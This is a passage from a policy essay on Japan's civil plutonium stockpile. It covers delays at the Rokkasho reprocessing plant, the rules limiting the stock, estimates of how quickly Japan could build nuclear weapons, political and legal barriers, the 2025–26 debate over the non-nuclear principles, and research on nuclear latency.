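The change made it much harder for Washington to restrict Japanese reprocessing. Before 1988, it could do so by withholding approval. Now it would have to suspend or end an agreement with a close ally, and it would need a reason for acting then and not earlier.

### The stock at the end of 2025

Japan's Cabinet Office publishes figures for the stock by place and form. The last column of the table shows each amount divided by the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg.

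| Where and in what form | Plutonium (kg) | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|
| MOX powder etc. at reprocessing plants | 3,781 | 473 |
| MOX powder etc. at the fuel fabrication plant | 3,267 | 408 |
| Finished fuel at the fabrication plant | 640 | 80 |
| Fresh fuel at commercial reactors | 1,700 | 213 |
| Fresh fuel for Joyo and Monju | 411 | 51 |
| Research facilities | 113 | 14 |
| **All in Japan** | **9,911** | **1,239** |
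| Britain | 21,693 | 2,712 |
| France | 12,788 | 1,599 |
| **Total** | **44,392** | **5,549** |

About 71% of the 9.9 tonnes of plutonium in Japan is powder or other material that has not been made into finished fuel. Japan has over three times as much stored abroad, but it would have to bring that plutonium home before using it for weapons, so the domestic stock matters more for estimating how quickly Japan could make them.

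The MOX fuel that raised the domestic stock in 2025 contained plutonium that Japan already owned in France. A French factory had made it into 32 fuel assemblies for the Takahama power station, and they arrived by ship in November. Each assembly held about 40 kg of plutonium, or five significant quantities, for a total of 1,283 kg. The stock in France fell by almost the same amount, so Japan's overall total stayed at 44.4 tonnes. Plutonium leaves the count only when a reactor irradiates it, so Japan has to increase its domestic stock before it can burn the plutonium it holds in Europe.

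Other countries hold far more. At the end of 2024 Britain had 140.9 tonnes of unirradiated civil plutonium, France 113.7, Russia 66.1 and the United States 49.4, according to the Cabinet Office, while China did not report a figure. These totals count plutonium by location, so the British and French figures include what they store for Japan. All five countries have nuclear weapons. Among the non-nuclear-weapon states listed, Germany reported 0.0 tonnes, Belgium less than 50 kg and Switzerland less than 2 kg. Like Japan, Germany sent large amounts of spent fuel to Britain and France, but it burned most of the plutonium as MOX and transferred some to other owners. This suggests that Japan's stockpile results more from the failure of its MOX programme than from reprocessing itself.

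Spent fuel in Japan contains another 201 tonnes of plutonium, about four and a half times the separated stock. This plutonium can't be used until someone reprocesses the fuel, but nearly 27 tonnes of it are already at reprocessing plants, mostly in the storage pools at Rokkasho.

### Rokkasho's completion date

The Rokkasho reprocessing plant, in Aomori prefecture in northern Japan, is meant to replace Tokai and the European contracts. Its owner, Japan Nuclear Fuel, began construction in 1993 and planned to finish in 1997. It has since postponed completion 27 times, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). Test runs that began in 2006 separated about 3.6 tonnes of plutonium, which is still there. Problems with the furnace that melts high-level waste into glass then halted the tests for about three and a half years. After Fukushima, the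 new Nuclear Regulation Authority applied much stricter safety standards, and its review has caused most of the recent delay.

In *Japan's never ending reprocessing saga* (2023), Tatsujiro Suzuki, a former vice-chairman of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that the company's mid-2024 target for completing the Rokkasho plant was probably "just another wishful plan". In August 2024 the company postponed completion by two and a half years, to the fiscal year ending in March 2027. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024), a major reason was the unfinished review of the company's model of the ground under the plant, which the earthquake-resistant design relies on.

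Completion by March 2027 now looks very unlikely too. By May 2026 Aomori's governor was saying that it "will definitely be delayed", while the government's chief spokesman maintained that the deadline stood. On 8 June Japan Nuclear Fuel finished explaining its detailed design to the regulator, more than six months late. The news agency Kyodo reported that the company still needed three to four months to prepare a corrected application and that the end of the review was not in sight. On 12 June the power company Kansai Electric nonetheless told Fukui prefecture that the target had not changed, because workers would test the furnace and do other jobs in parallel.

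In July the governor asked for a new schedule with a better chance of being met, according to Kyodo. The work required before completion had also grown. After discussions with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, Japan Nuclear Fuel said in its progress report of 28 July that it would start processing leftover solutions and liquid waste before completion, rather than afterwards as planned. The authority's record of a meeting on 7 September shows that the company was still preparing the corrected application and working out how to handle these trial operations.

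Kansai Electric also cares about the date because it has promised Fukui, where its reactors are, to move spent fuel out of the prefecture, and its plan for doing so includes Rokkasho. In August it again stressed that the plan was unaffected, Kyodo reported. The need to move spent fuel gives the companies a reason to start reprocessing even if they have no immediate use for the plutonium.

### No plutonium without a purpose

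Since the early 1990s, Japan has followed a self-imposed rule against holding plutonium without a specific purpose. In practice, the power companies meet this rule by publishing a plan every year that states how much plutonium they own and where and when they intend to use it. The rule does not limit the amount, and a company does not break it if its plan is delayed. Japan's stock grew past 40 tonnes while the rule was in force.

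At the end of 2025, for example, Tokyo Electric and Chubu Electric held 418 kg of plutonium in fresh MOX fuel at power stations where no reactor is now ready to burn it. The fuel has gone unused for more than a decade but still has a specific purpose.

In July 2018, two weeks after the initial term of the American agreement ended, Japan's Atomic Energy Commission adopted stricter Basic Principles. Japan would reduce its stockpile and not let it exceed its current level. The latest figure, for the end of 2017, was 47.3 tonnes, so the principles imply a ceiling of about 47 tonnes. The government would approve reprocessing only in the amounts needed for MOX fuel, and the companies would help one another use up the plutonium stored in Europe.

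The government has a way to enforce this. Japan Nuclear Fuel's provisional operating plan (2026) states only how much the plant could process. How much it may process depends on a medium-term plan that a public body, the Nuclear Reprocessing Organization of Japan, draws up based on supply and demand. The economy minister must approve that plan.

The figures for the next few years test how tightly the rule works. Japan's fiscal years begin in April.

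| Fiscal year | Rokkasho's expected output (tonnes) | Planned MOX use (tonnes) | Total stock at year's end (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0 | 0.7 | 43.7 |
| 2027 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 43.6 |
| 2028 | 1.4 | 0 | 45.0 |
| 2029 | 0.7 | no figure yet | – |
| 2030 | 3.2 | no figure yet | – |

In fiscal 2028, Rokkasho would separate 1.4 tonnes of plutonium while the reactors burned none. A planning paper submitted to the Commission shows that the medium-term plan still has Rokkasho processing 70 tonnes of spent fuel in 2027 and 170 tonnes in 2028. These are the full amounts that Japan Nuclear Fuel considers possible, with no reduction to balance supply and demand.

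Four reactors are licensed and equipped to burn MOX: two at Takahama and one each at Ikata and Genkai. According to the same paper, their combined guideline use is 2.1 tonnes a year, three times what the companies plan for 2026. Fuel supply appears to be the main constraint. The owners of Ikata and Genkai had no fresh MOX at their reactors at the end of 2025, and the November shipment to Takahama contains roughly as much plutonium as the companies plan to burn in all three years.

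Japan would stay under its 47.3-tonne ceiling through fiscal 2028. If Rokkasho then separated 3.9 tonnes over the next two years and no reactor burned any plutonium, the stock would reach 48.9 tonnes. To stay within the ceiling, the four reactors would have to use at least 1.6 tonnes in that time. They could do so at their guideline rate, but only with fuel from Europe, because the MOX factory at Rokkasho will not start production until fiscal 2030. *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) puts the plutonium in the factory's first year of fuel at 2.0 tonnes.

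The gap would be much wider at full capacity. Takubo and von Hippel (2023), in *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again*, cite the power companies' estimate that Rokkasho would then separate 6.6 tonnes a year. If four reactors burned 2.1 tonnes, 4.5 tonnes would be left over, or about 560 significant quantities a year. Burning it all would take about 13 reactors at the same average rate. The companies aim to have at least 12 by fiscal 2030, but they are adding reactors slowly because each needs local consent. In September 2026 the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy was still preparing briefing material on the role of MOX. The city of Yonago, near the Shimane power station, published that material.

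Japan would hold a large stock of plutonium even if its reactors used it as fast as Rokkasho produced it. The operators say that plutonium from Rokkasho will take about four years to reach a power station as fuel. If that delay persisted at full output, about 26 tonnes would be on its way to power stations at any time, all of it intended for use as fuel. That is well over twice the amount in Japan now.

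In March, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) found the companies' plans for fiscal 2026 reasonable but commented only provisionally on the next two years, since circumstances might change. It described the coming increase as temporary and "strongly" asked the operators to balance supply and demand, keep the stock to the minimum necessary, and do more to use the plutonium held abroad. It also asked for longer-term plans and for each company to list its foreign and domestic plutonium separately.

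The Basic Principles improve on the older rule because anyone can compare a stock of 45.0 tonnes with a ceiling of 47.3 tonnes, whereas a statement of purpose can't be checked this way. But the Commission could revise the ceiling, which also leaves more than two tonnes of room for growth from 2026 levels and covers plutonium in Europe and Japan together. Japan could use up its European stock, replace it with plutonium from Rokkasho and report a stable total, while the amount held in Japan grew several times over.

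Japan could reduce the total faster by transferring ownership of the plutonium it stores in Britain. Britain has said for years that it is willing to take ownership of foreign plutonium at Sellafield if the commercial terms are acceptable. Such a deal would cut Japan's stock to about 22.7 tonnes without burning any in reactors. Four reactors working at their guideline rate would need about ten years to burn the plutonium held in Britain, even if a factory existed to make it into fuel.

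### The argument over reprocessing

Officials regard spent fuel as a domestic energy reserve for a country with almost no others. This argument has more appeal when oil is scarce. *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, June 2026) reported that Japan had restarted its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa station to meet electricity demand during a global oil crisis. Critics answer that the reserve is small, since less than a quarter of the spent fuel becomes new fuel and more than half of that is reprocessed uranium, which generally needs enriching again. A government worried about supply could instead stockpile ordinary uranium, which costs less and is of no direct use in a bomb. Supporters reply that recycling in ordinary reactors preserves the technology for breeders, which would extract far more energy, though after Monju there is no date for their arrival.

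The government also says that reprocessing cuts the volume of high-level waste to about a quarter. That is true of the glass blocks the plant produces, but the MOX fuel also becomes spent fuel after use. Spent MOX fuel stays hot longer than spent uranium fuel, so it needs more room or more cooling time before burial. France can reprocess it, and Kansai Electric plans to start sending spent fuel there for a trial in fiscal 2027, but Japan has no plant designed to reprocess spent MOX fuel routinely.

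The critics' strongest argument is cost. *Rokkasho costs rise again* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2025) reports official estimates of 3.7 trillion yen for construction and 15.6 trillion yen for the whole project. A Commission subcommittee calculated in 2011 that reprocessing all spent fuel would cost about 2 yen per kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity, roughly twice as much as burying the fuel directly. Defenders say much of the money is already spent. This is true of construction, but most of the 15.6 trillion yen is for other things, mainly decades of operation, and Japan could still avoid a large part of it. Japan would still have to pay to dismantle the plant, because test runs have already contaminated it.

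A better defence of reprocessing is that stopping it would also cause problems. Aomori accepted the country's spent fuel for reprocessing, and a 1998 memorandum provides for the fuel's removal if the project fails. Power stations with full storage pools would then have to take fuel back or shut down. When the Commission compared the options in the mid-2000s, it added the cost of replacing that lost electricity to the cost of direct burial, and found reprocessing cheaper. Critics point out that dry casks, which are large steel or concrete containers cooled by air, can hold spent fuel safely for decades at low cost. Casks would solve the shortage of storage space, but a prefecture that agreed to host a reprocessing plant might still refuse to store spent fuel long term. Japan may therefore keep reprocessing largely to honour promises about waste, even if the plutonium has little value as fuel.

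Critics also worry about the precedent. South Korea's spent fuel pools are filling up, it imports most of its energy, and it has long objected that the United States gives Japan advance consent to reprocess but withholds it from South Korea. Japan replies that it earned American trust through decades of openness and inspection. But South Korea also receives the IAEA's broader conclusion, so a clean record cannot by itself explain the difference. In November 2025 the United States said it would support a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea.

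## What stands between the stockpile and a weapon

Most of Japan's plutonium is in Britain and France, and Japan could not bring it home without the cooperation of both governments. Neither would likely release it to a country that had just decided to build weapons, and a ship carrying tonnes of plutonium is hard to hide. This barrier is strong, but it does little to keep Japan from building weapons, because the plutonium already in the country would be enough for a large arsenal.

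The form of the domestic plutonium is a much weaker obstacle. It is mostly oxide powder and unused fuel, and a well-prepared state could convert it within weeks.

### The weapon and the missile

Nuclear material is only the first requirement for a weapon. *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and Horizontal Proliferation in the Asia-Pacific Region* (Carlson, 2022) uses "weaponization" for the rest of the work needed to produce one, including its design and non-nuclear parts. A state then has to deploy the weapon. Safeguards track nuclear material, and Carlson points out that weaponization is much harder for outsiders to monitor. A state could do much of it in secret, and many of the activities also have civilian uses. Inspectors are therefore least likely to notice the steps that Japan would still have to take.

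The Congressional Research Service report *Japan's Nuclear Future* judged that Japan appeared to lack expertise in bomb design, reliable delivery vehicles, test sites and an intelligence programme able to protect and conceal its weapons. *Japan's Nuclear Hedge*, a 2013 study by Samuels and Schoff, adds a command system to the list. It also found that scientists with relevant skills were scattered across Japanese industry and research, in fields with ordinary civilian uses, and that a wide gulf separated them from defence planners. A government could close that gulf, but it would take more than a few weeks.

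Aircraft are vulnerable to interception, so states usually prefer to deliver nuclear weapons by ballistic missile. Japan has space rockets but no ballistic missiles. Its main rockets burn liquid fuel and would make poor missiles. The solid-fuel M-V was better suited, but the government discontinued it in 2006 because of cost. Some members of parliament objected that Japan should keep the technology for possible military use. A smaller solid-fuel rocket, the Epsilon, succeeded the M-V. None of these rockets was designed to hit a target.

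Japan has since begun to acquire long-range conventional weapons. Its 2022 defence plan included American Tomahawk cruise missiles and mass production of Japanese long-range missiles, according to *日本拟年内修订“安保三文件”* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster, CCTV. Fitting a nuclear warhead to a missile would be a separate and difficult job, but Japan is gaining experience of long-range strike that it lacked in 2013.

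### Plutonium from power reactors

People in Japan's nuclear industry have long argued that the stockpile is the wrong kind of plutonium for weapons. Military programmes have traditionally used plutonium from fuel that spent only a short time in a reactor. At least 93% of this "weapons-grade" material is plutonium-239, the isotope weapon designers prefer. Plutonium from ordinary power-reactor fuel typically contains around 55%, according to Carlson.

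The Council for Nuclear Fuel Cycle, an industry body in Tokyo, conceded that someone could make a nuclear device from this "reactor-grade" plutonium, but maintained that the device would be too heavy, bulky and dangerous to be a practical weapon. It also argued that no country had built an arsenal that way and none ever would.

The American government disagrees. The US Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997) states that virtually any combination of plutonium isotopes can be used in a weapon, though some are less convenient or efficient. It adds that advanced nuclear powers such as the United States and Russia could use reactor-grade plutonium to make weapons generally comparable to their existing ones. The department has also disclosed that a 1962 underground test in Nevada used reactor-grade plutonium, but it withheld the quantity.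 Some sceptics dispute that the material was reactor-grade.

In *Commercial Plutonium a Bomb Material*, Gilinsky, Goodwin and Sokolski (2017) replied directly to the Japanese council. They drew on Goodwin's experience as a former associate director of Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, to vouch for the government's statement. They called the council's thinking 70 years out of date and argued that the old difficulties are irrelevant to an industrially advanced country.

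That goes a little further than the official statement, which concerned countries with decades of weapons experience. Japan is industrially advanced but has never designed or tested a bomb. Still, few outside the industry support its claim that the plutonium is unusable. Carlson writes that in principle almost all plutonium counts as weapon-usable, and the IAEA applies the same 8 kg planning figure to reactor-grade and weapons-grade plutonium. Japan might not choose it, however. Samuels and Schoff expect reactor-grade plutonium to cause extra difficulties and delay, and they think Japan would more likely use highly enriched uranium from its centrifuge plant at Rokkasho. In that case, the stockpile that worries Japan's neighbours might not supply its first weapons.

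### Estimates from a weekend to a decade

Published estimates of how long Japan would need to build a weapon vary widely. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control scholar, collected many of the older ones in Arms Control Wonk's *How Long For Japan To Build A Deterrent?* (2006). Two recent ones appeared in Reuters' *Trump shock spurs Japan to think about the unthinkable* (2025). The shortest comes from a 2007 speech that Acton quotes sceptically in *Japan a "long weekend" from the Bomb* (2007).

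| Time needed | Who estimated it | What Japan would have at the end |
|---|---|---|
| "A long weekend" | Unnamed experts, 2007 | Not specified |
| Six months | A Japanese strategist, 1976 | A nuclear weapon |
| As little as six months | A senior Japanese lawmaker, 2025 | A nuclear weapon |
| Likely within months | Levite and Dalton, 2026 | Nuclear weapons |
| A couple of years | Jennifer Kavanagh of the think tank Defense Priorities, 2025 | A device small enough for a missile |
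| 3–5 years | American intelligence, 1967 | A warhead for a ballistic missile |
| At least 3–5 years | A study for the Japanese government, 2006 | Trial production of a miniaturised warhead |
| At least a decade | The longest estimate that Samuels and Schoff found | In some studies, an arsenal that could survive an attack |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as finished. Building one bomb that a lorry could carry is a much smaller project than building a warhead that survives a missile flight, and an arsenal that could survive a first strike might also require submarines. The 2006 study also assumed that Japan would not use plutonium from its power reactors, so its estimate included time to produce better material. Lewis thinks a government would plan this way. He writes that a commentator can imagine quickly assembling a bomb from reactor fuel, but an official asking for billions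 of dollars would want to do the job properly.

The shorter figures rarely come with stated assumptions. Lewis could not find the origin of "six months", though Arms Control Wonk (2007) later traced it to a conversation in 1976. A more exact version, 183 days, is attributed to a Japanese official, or sometimes a politician, quoted in a 1995 magazine. Lewis could find nobody who had seen the article, and the claim seemed to him to have originated in China. By contrast, the 2006 study, which the newspaper Sankei Shimbun revealed, put the cost at $1.7–2.5 billion. DefenceTalk's *Japan needs 3-5 years for nukes* (2006) noted that the study contradicted government statements that Japan could develop weapons quickly.

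Carlson objects that the phrase "just a screwdriver turn away" leaves out everything except the plutonium, and the same objection applies to the shortest estimates in general. The phrase would fit a country that had already built all the other parts. In 1994 the Sunday Times reported a British defence ministry claim that Japan had built them, and might even have a bomb that lacked only its plutonium. Levite cited this story to support his earlier estimate of a few months. Lewis objects that Levite did not examine whether the story was credible, including whether Japan could use plutonium from spent reactor fuel or deliver the weapon.

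The longer figures are more credible for a force Japan could rely on, because they are based on a defined product and a plan for making it. But they assume the government would insist on a good weapon, and in an emergency it might settle for a crude one. On the evidence, a year or two seems a reasonable estimate for a first usable device if Japan started from its known position, and less if it had secretly prepared. A crude weapon would also be dangerous to own. An analysis in Lawfare warns of a "valley of vulnerability", in which Japan would have provoked its neighbours while its force was still far weaker than theirs.

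### Laws, suppliers and the American alliance

The Atomic Energy Basic Act of 1955 restricts nuclear research, development and use to peaceful purposes. In 2012 parliament added "national security" to the reasons for ensuring nuclear safety. The government denied that this weakened the restriction, but Samuels and Schoff consider the law arguably less clear than before. The act is an ordinary statute that parliament could amend again.

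The constitution is less of an obstacle than its pacifist reputation suggests. In 1957 Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi had his legal advisers declare that the constitution allowed nuclear weapons for self-defence, and Shinzo Abe's government repeated this in 2006. To build a weapon without breaking international law, Japan would also have to leave the NPT, which it could do at short notice.

The best-known commitment is the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, which Prime Minister Eisaku Sato announced in 1967. Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. Parliament adopted the principles as a resolution in 1971 but never made them law. Sato privately called them "nonsense", and he soon presented them as part of a wider policy that included reliance on American nuclear weapons. For decades his successors ignored the possibility that American ships were bringing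 nuclear weapons into Japanese ports. The ban on entry has therefore always been weaker in practice than the bans on possession and production.

Foreign suppliers could impose heavier penalties. Japan bought its reactor fuel on the condition that it be used peacefully, so a weapons programme could cut off new supplies and might oblige Japan to return the fuel it already has. Washington could also suspend or end the 1988 agreement. Samuels and Schoff add that manufacturers such as Hitachi and Mitsubishi could lose overseas nuclear projects, and that Japanese firms in general might face a backlash in China and South Korea.

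A government could decide to accept these consequences, and most would arrive only after it had decided. Japan has already endured the shutdown of all its reactors after Fukushima, so losing nuclear fuel would be very harmful but not unthinkable. The threat of these consequences is strongest in normal times, when Japan has little reason to want a bomb.

The American alliance, by contrast, reduces Japan's motive to build a weapon. The United States promises to defend Japan with its full military power, including nuclear weapons if necessary, a promise often called the nuclear umbrella. In 1965 Sato asked for a specific nuclear pledge against China and received it. Since 2011 officials from the two countries have met regularly to discuss nuclear threats and strategy, and some Japanese participants have visited American submarine and missile facilities.

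Some Japanese still doubt the American promise to defend Japan. When North Korea's missiles could not reach the United States, they worried that Washington would not take the threat to Japan seriously enough. As North Korea came closer to being able to hit American cities, they worried that Washington would be too afraid of an attack to respond. The alliance is the most important barrier to a Japanese weapon, but it is also the barrier Japan controls least.

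### Who could block a decision

Japanese voters have consistently opposed nuclear weapons. More than 75% supported the Three Principles in polls late in the Cold War, and surveys in 2006 and 2013 found similar support. Politicians were more divided. In a 2012 survey of parliamentary candidates, more than half said Japan should never consider its own weapons, while about a third wanted to keep the option open, depending on the international situation.

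Hymans (2011) argues in *Veto Players, Nuclear Energy, and Nonproliferation* that too many people look only at what leaders and voters want. He thinks a Japanese decision to build nuclear weapons would require the agreement of many "veto players", actors able to block a major change of policy. In a shorter version for the Belfer Center, *Nuclear Policy Gridlock in Japan*, he lists three in the 1960s and six by the 2000s: the prime minister, the economy ministry, the power companies, the manufacturers of nuclear equipment, the Atomic Energy Commission and the prefectural governors. India's prime minister could decide on nuclear weapons in secret in 1998 because he faced no comparable resistance.

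Hymans also examined who owns the plutonium. Of the roughly 35 tonnes in the official figures for 2009, only about two were both state-owned and inside Japan, and these belonged to a research agency whose board included people from the power companies. His most vivid evidence concerns civilian energy. In July 2011, Prime Minister Naoto Kan announced that Japan should give up nuclear power, and within hours the other players forced him to call this a personal opinion.

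Samuels and Schoff reply that opposition would not necessarily stop a weapons programme. Two tonnes of plutonium would be enough for several hundred weapons. The private company that holds much of the rest works under close government supervision, and the government could place weapons work in a prefecture with a friendly governor. Japan has also repeatedly loosened its military restrictions, including those on fighter jets, aerial refuelling and overseas deployments. They think a government with a strong enough motive would overcome the obstacles.

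The history of Rokkasho fits Hymans's claim that nuclear policy in Japan is extraordinarily hard to change. But it is weaker evidence about weapons, because power companies and governors have an established role in energy projects that they might not have in a defence emergency. His argument is more useful for predicting how long a move to weapons would take. The restrictions that Samuels and Schoff describe fell over decades and in public. A Japanese government would probably need a long and visible political fight before it could start building weapons, and that fight would give other countries a warning that inspectors could not.

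### The debate since December 2025

That fight may have begun, though so far on a narrower question. On 18 December 2025 a senior official told reporters that Japan should possess nuclear weapons, according to Jiji Press' *Senior Japan Official Backs Possession of Nuclear Weapons* (2025). In a press conference transcript from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, a Kyodo reporter described the official as in charge of national security at the Prime Minister's Office. Azhari (2025) reported for Arab News Japan that the official pointed to China, Russia and North Korea and questioned whether Japan could trust American protection. But the official thought the policy would be difficult to change under Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who seemed to have no intention of revising the principles.

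The next day, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara reaffirmed all three non-nuclear principles and rejected the idea of stationing American nuclear weapons in Japan (Jiji Press, *Japan Reaffirms Commitment to Three Non-Nuclear Principles*, 2025). He declined to comment on the official's remark (Kelly and Geddie, *Japan reaffirms no-nukes pledge after official floats weapons idea*).

China's foreign ministry called the remark a sign of resurgent Japanese militarism. Chinese critics also brought up the plutonium. NewsX quoted an unnamed Chinese nuclear scientist who accused Japan of stockpiling nuclear fuel "under the pretext of civilian nuclear power".

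During 2026 the argument moved to the ban on nuclear weapons entering Japan. In June the Japan Innovation Party, Takaichi's junior coalition partner, called for a "realistic review" of the ban. Xinhua's *Japan PM's Office pressed JIP to go further in calling for review* (2026) cites a Mainichi newspaper report that the Prime Minister's Office had urged the party to go further. One reason was a new American nuclear cruise missile, expected after 2032, which submarines could carry into the base at Yokosuka.

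Takaichi kept her own position vague. At the Hiroshima and Nagasaki ceremonies in August, she described the three non-nuclear principles as current policy but, unlike her predecessors, did not promise to keep them. CGTN's *Takaichi's nuclear ambiguity signals Japan's remilitarization drive* (2026) criticised this change. On 14 October she told parliament there was "still room for discussion" about the principles' wording in Japan's main security documents, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026).

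By November the leading proposal was to keep the principles but allow nuclear weapons to enter Japan in an emergency, according to a Kyodo report relayed in Xinhua's *Japan mulls allowing nuclear weapons entry in emergencies in security policy review* (2026). The Asahi newspaper reported that the government was also considering removing a reference to the principles from its rules on arms exports, according to Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency and has an interest in the story, but in these cases it was passing on reports from named Japanese media.

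On 4 December CCTV cited Japanese reports that a government panel would probably favour keeping all three principles. The panel also planned to record the view that the ban on entry needs discussion. The government hopes to finish the revised documents by 18 December, years ahead of schedule. Brookings' *Japan's national security* attributes the hurry to the continuous deterioration of Japan's security environment since 2022.

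An emergency exception would apply to American weapons and would not bring Japan any closer to building its own. *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles* (Lu, 2026), a Xinhua column, nonetheless calls it the easiest first step towards a nuclear-armed Japan. The exception could as easily make a Japanese bomb less likely. The official who wanted one doubted American protection, and American weapons in Japanese ports might reduce that doubt. Sato originally favoured nuclear weapons and changed his mind partly because Washington offered strong assurances.

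### Hedge or by-product

Some Japanese leaders wanted the option to build a bomb. Kishi believed Japan needed nuclear weapons to have influence in the world, and an early member of the Atomic Energy Commission recalled repeated pressure to do basic research on making a bomb. In the late 1960s Sato's government secretly commissioned academics to study an independent nuclear force. They advised against it, mainly because American protection was sufficient, Japan's crowded cities were vulnerable and the country would become isolated.

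Officials could reject the bomb and still value the ability to build it. A 1969 Foreign Ministry paper stated that Japan would "keep the economic and technical potential for the production of nuclear weapons", whether or not it joined the NPT. In 1971 Takuya Kubo, a senior defence official, argued that a visible capability, meant to influence the United States more than Japan's enemies, would make Washington worry about proliferation and so keep protecting Japan. A 1995 Defense Agency study again dismissed the value of nuclear weapons for Japan but left room to reconsider if North Korea acquired them, on Samuels and Schoff's reading.

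After Fukushima, two politicians who had both served as defence minister by the end of 2012 publicly linked nuclear power to the ability to build a weapon. Satoshi Morimoto described nuclear power as the basis of a latent deterrent. Shigeru Ishiba, who later became prime minister, wanted to keep commercial reactors because they would allow Japan to produce a warhead quickly. *Japan's nuclear latency* (Albessard, 2022) notes that such statements have always accompanied an official policy of relying on American protection while calling for disarmament.

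Samuels and Schoff conclude that Japan has deliberately hedged for decades. Hymans accepts that some leaders, notably Yasuhiro Nakasone, once hoped for a breakout option. But he thinks power companies, ministries and other actors took over the nuclear programme for their own purposes, and that it continues out of inertia. The Arms Control Association's *Japan's Misguided Plutonium Policy* likewise traces the stockpile to five decades of technological and policy failure.

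Japan's plutonium stockpile is better explained as a by-product of its civilian nuclear programme than as a weapons option. Delays to breeder reactors, foreign reprocessing contracts and promises about spent fuel account for the accumulation without any military motive. A government that wanted a weapons option would have needed a few hundred kilograms at home and had little use for tens of tonnes in Europe. It would also have had good reason to prepare the weapon itself, and there is little public evidence that Japan has done so.

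But the hedging papers may help explain why nobody stopped it. Officials who valued the option only had to avoid opposing a plutonium programme that the energy ministry and the power companies already wanted.

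## What latent capability has done: deterrence, bargaining and provocation

A state's ability to build nuclear weapons can affect other countries even if the state never builds any. It may discourage an attack or persuade an ally to offer more protection, but it may also alarm a rival into bombing the state's nuclear facilities. How seriously other governments should take this ability depends partly on how often states that had it went on to build weapons.

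### How often latency has led to weapons

Most states that became able to produce weapons material have not acquired nuclear weapons. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) introduced the Nuclear Latency dataset, which covers 1939 to 2012 and uses enrichment and reprocessing plants as the test of latency. By that test, 31 countries became able to build nuclear weapons, and ten of them acquired an arsenal.

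That is about one in three, but it is not the chance that a country like Japan will build a bomb. Some of the ten, including the United States, had already decided to make weapons when they built their plants. The countries that obtained such plants are also not a random sample. The political scientist Nicholas Miller recounts in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that in the 1970s the United States blocked or restricted sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan.

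A list drawn up in advance avoids part of this problem. In 1977 a team led by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter named nine non-nuclear states that had full access to weapons material and that it estimated could build a weapon within a year: Japan, West Germany, South Africa, Belgium, Taiwan, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada and Sweden. Only South Africa went on to build any. But all the others except Sweden were under American protection at the time, so the list mainly shows that protected states tend to stay latent.

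*Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (Sagan, 2010) criticizes loose ways of counting nuclear-capable states. One political scientist estimated that 48 states were nuclear-capable in 1992. He assumed that anyone could buy uranium, and he treated car manufacturing, or car assembly combined with television production, as a sign of expertise in explosives and electronics. A later index ranked Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea in 2001, five years before North Korea tested a bomb. It also ranked Egypt, which had two research reactors, above South Africa, which had already built six weapons and still held hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

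Sagan thinks such indices confuse latency with self-sufficiency, meaning the ability to build a weapon eventually without foreign help. He adds that no country has ever done that, since even the first nuclear powers had help from foreign scientists or spies. He traces another inflated figure, that 35 to 40 countries could build weapons within months, to a 2004 speech by Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general. ElBaradei had said that 40 or more countries might have the know-how, but people who repeated the number often left out his condition that this would matter "if they have the required fissile material", meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium.

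Miller tested whether nuclear power stations make a country more likely to seek weapons. He found that 28 countries had built, inherited or started building power reactors but had not pursued a bomb by 2009. Between 1954 and 2000, countries with a working power reactor started weapons programmes at a rate of 0.17% a year, compared with 0.25% for countries without one. If the first group also includes countries with reactors under construction, the order reverses, to 0.51% and 0.20%. These percentages are less reliable than they look because the 0.17% comes from one country, Argentina, and the 0.51% from four.

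He then ran nine regressions, most of which adjusted for wealth and industry or for political conditions. None showed an effect of nuclear power distinguishable from zero. In one, the estimated odds of seeking weapons were 40% higher for countries with a power programme, but basic industrial capacity multiplied the odds by seven. With so few cases, the data cannot rule out a moderate effect of nuclear power, but they give little support for a large one.

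Miller's explanation is that a power programme makes weapons technically easier to build but politically harder to pursue, because foreign intelligence agencies watch the programme and foreign suppliers can cut it off. American assessments of weapons programmes were too low 15% of the time when the country had a power programme and 52% of the time when it did not. But they were too high 48% of the time with a power programme and 15% without one, so closer attention mostly replaced underestimates with overestimates. Countries that sought weapons alongside a power programme faced American sanctions in 29% of years, compared with 9% for those that sought weapons without one.

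Sweden shows how dependence on suppliers can restrain a weapons programme. Its planners wanted a power programme that would yield weapons plutonium as a by-product. But the reactors needed American heavy water, and later designs needed American enriched uranium, which the United States kept cheap partly to encourage this dependence. By the 1960s Sweden could not make weapons without wrecking its energy plans.

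Japan's nuclear industry would face the same threat of a cut-off. But Miller's figures are about power reactors, whereas Japan's latency comes from its enrichment and reprocessing plants. Such plants could also change what politicians want. Sagan points out that supporters of a bomb could argue that building one would now be easy, and that even a leader who held office briefly might have time to do it.

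### Deterring an attack without a weapon

Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the dataset's creators, has since developed a detailed theory of what states gain from latency. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the first chapter of his book *Influence Without Arms* (2024), describes three kinds of threat:

- In deterrence by proliferation, a state threatens to acquire nuclear weapons if another state does something it opposes. In 1961 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, said that Egypt would get them at any cost if Israel did.
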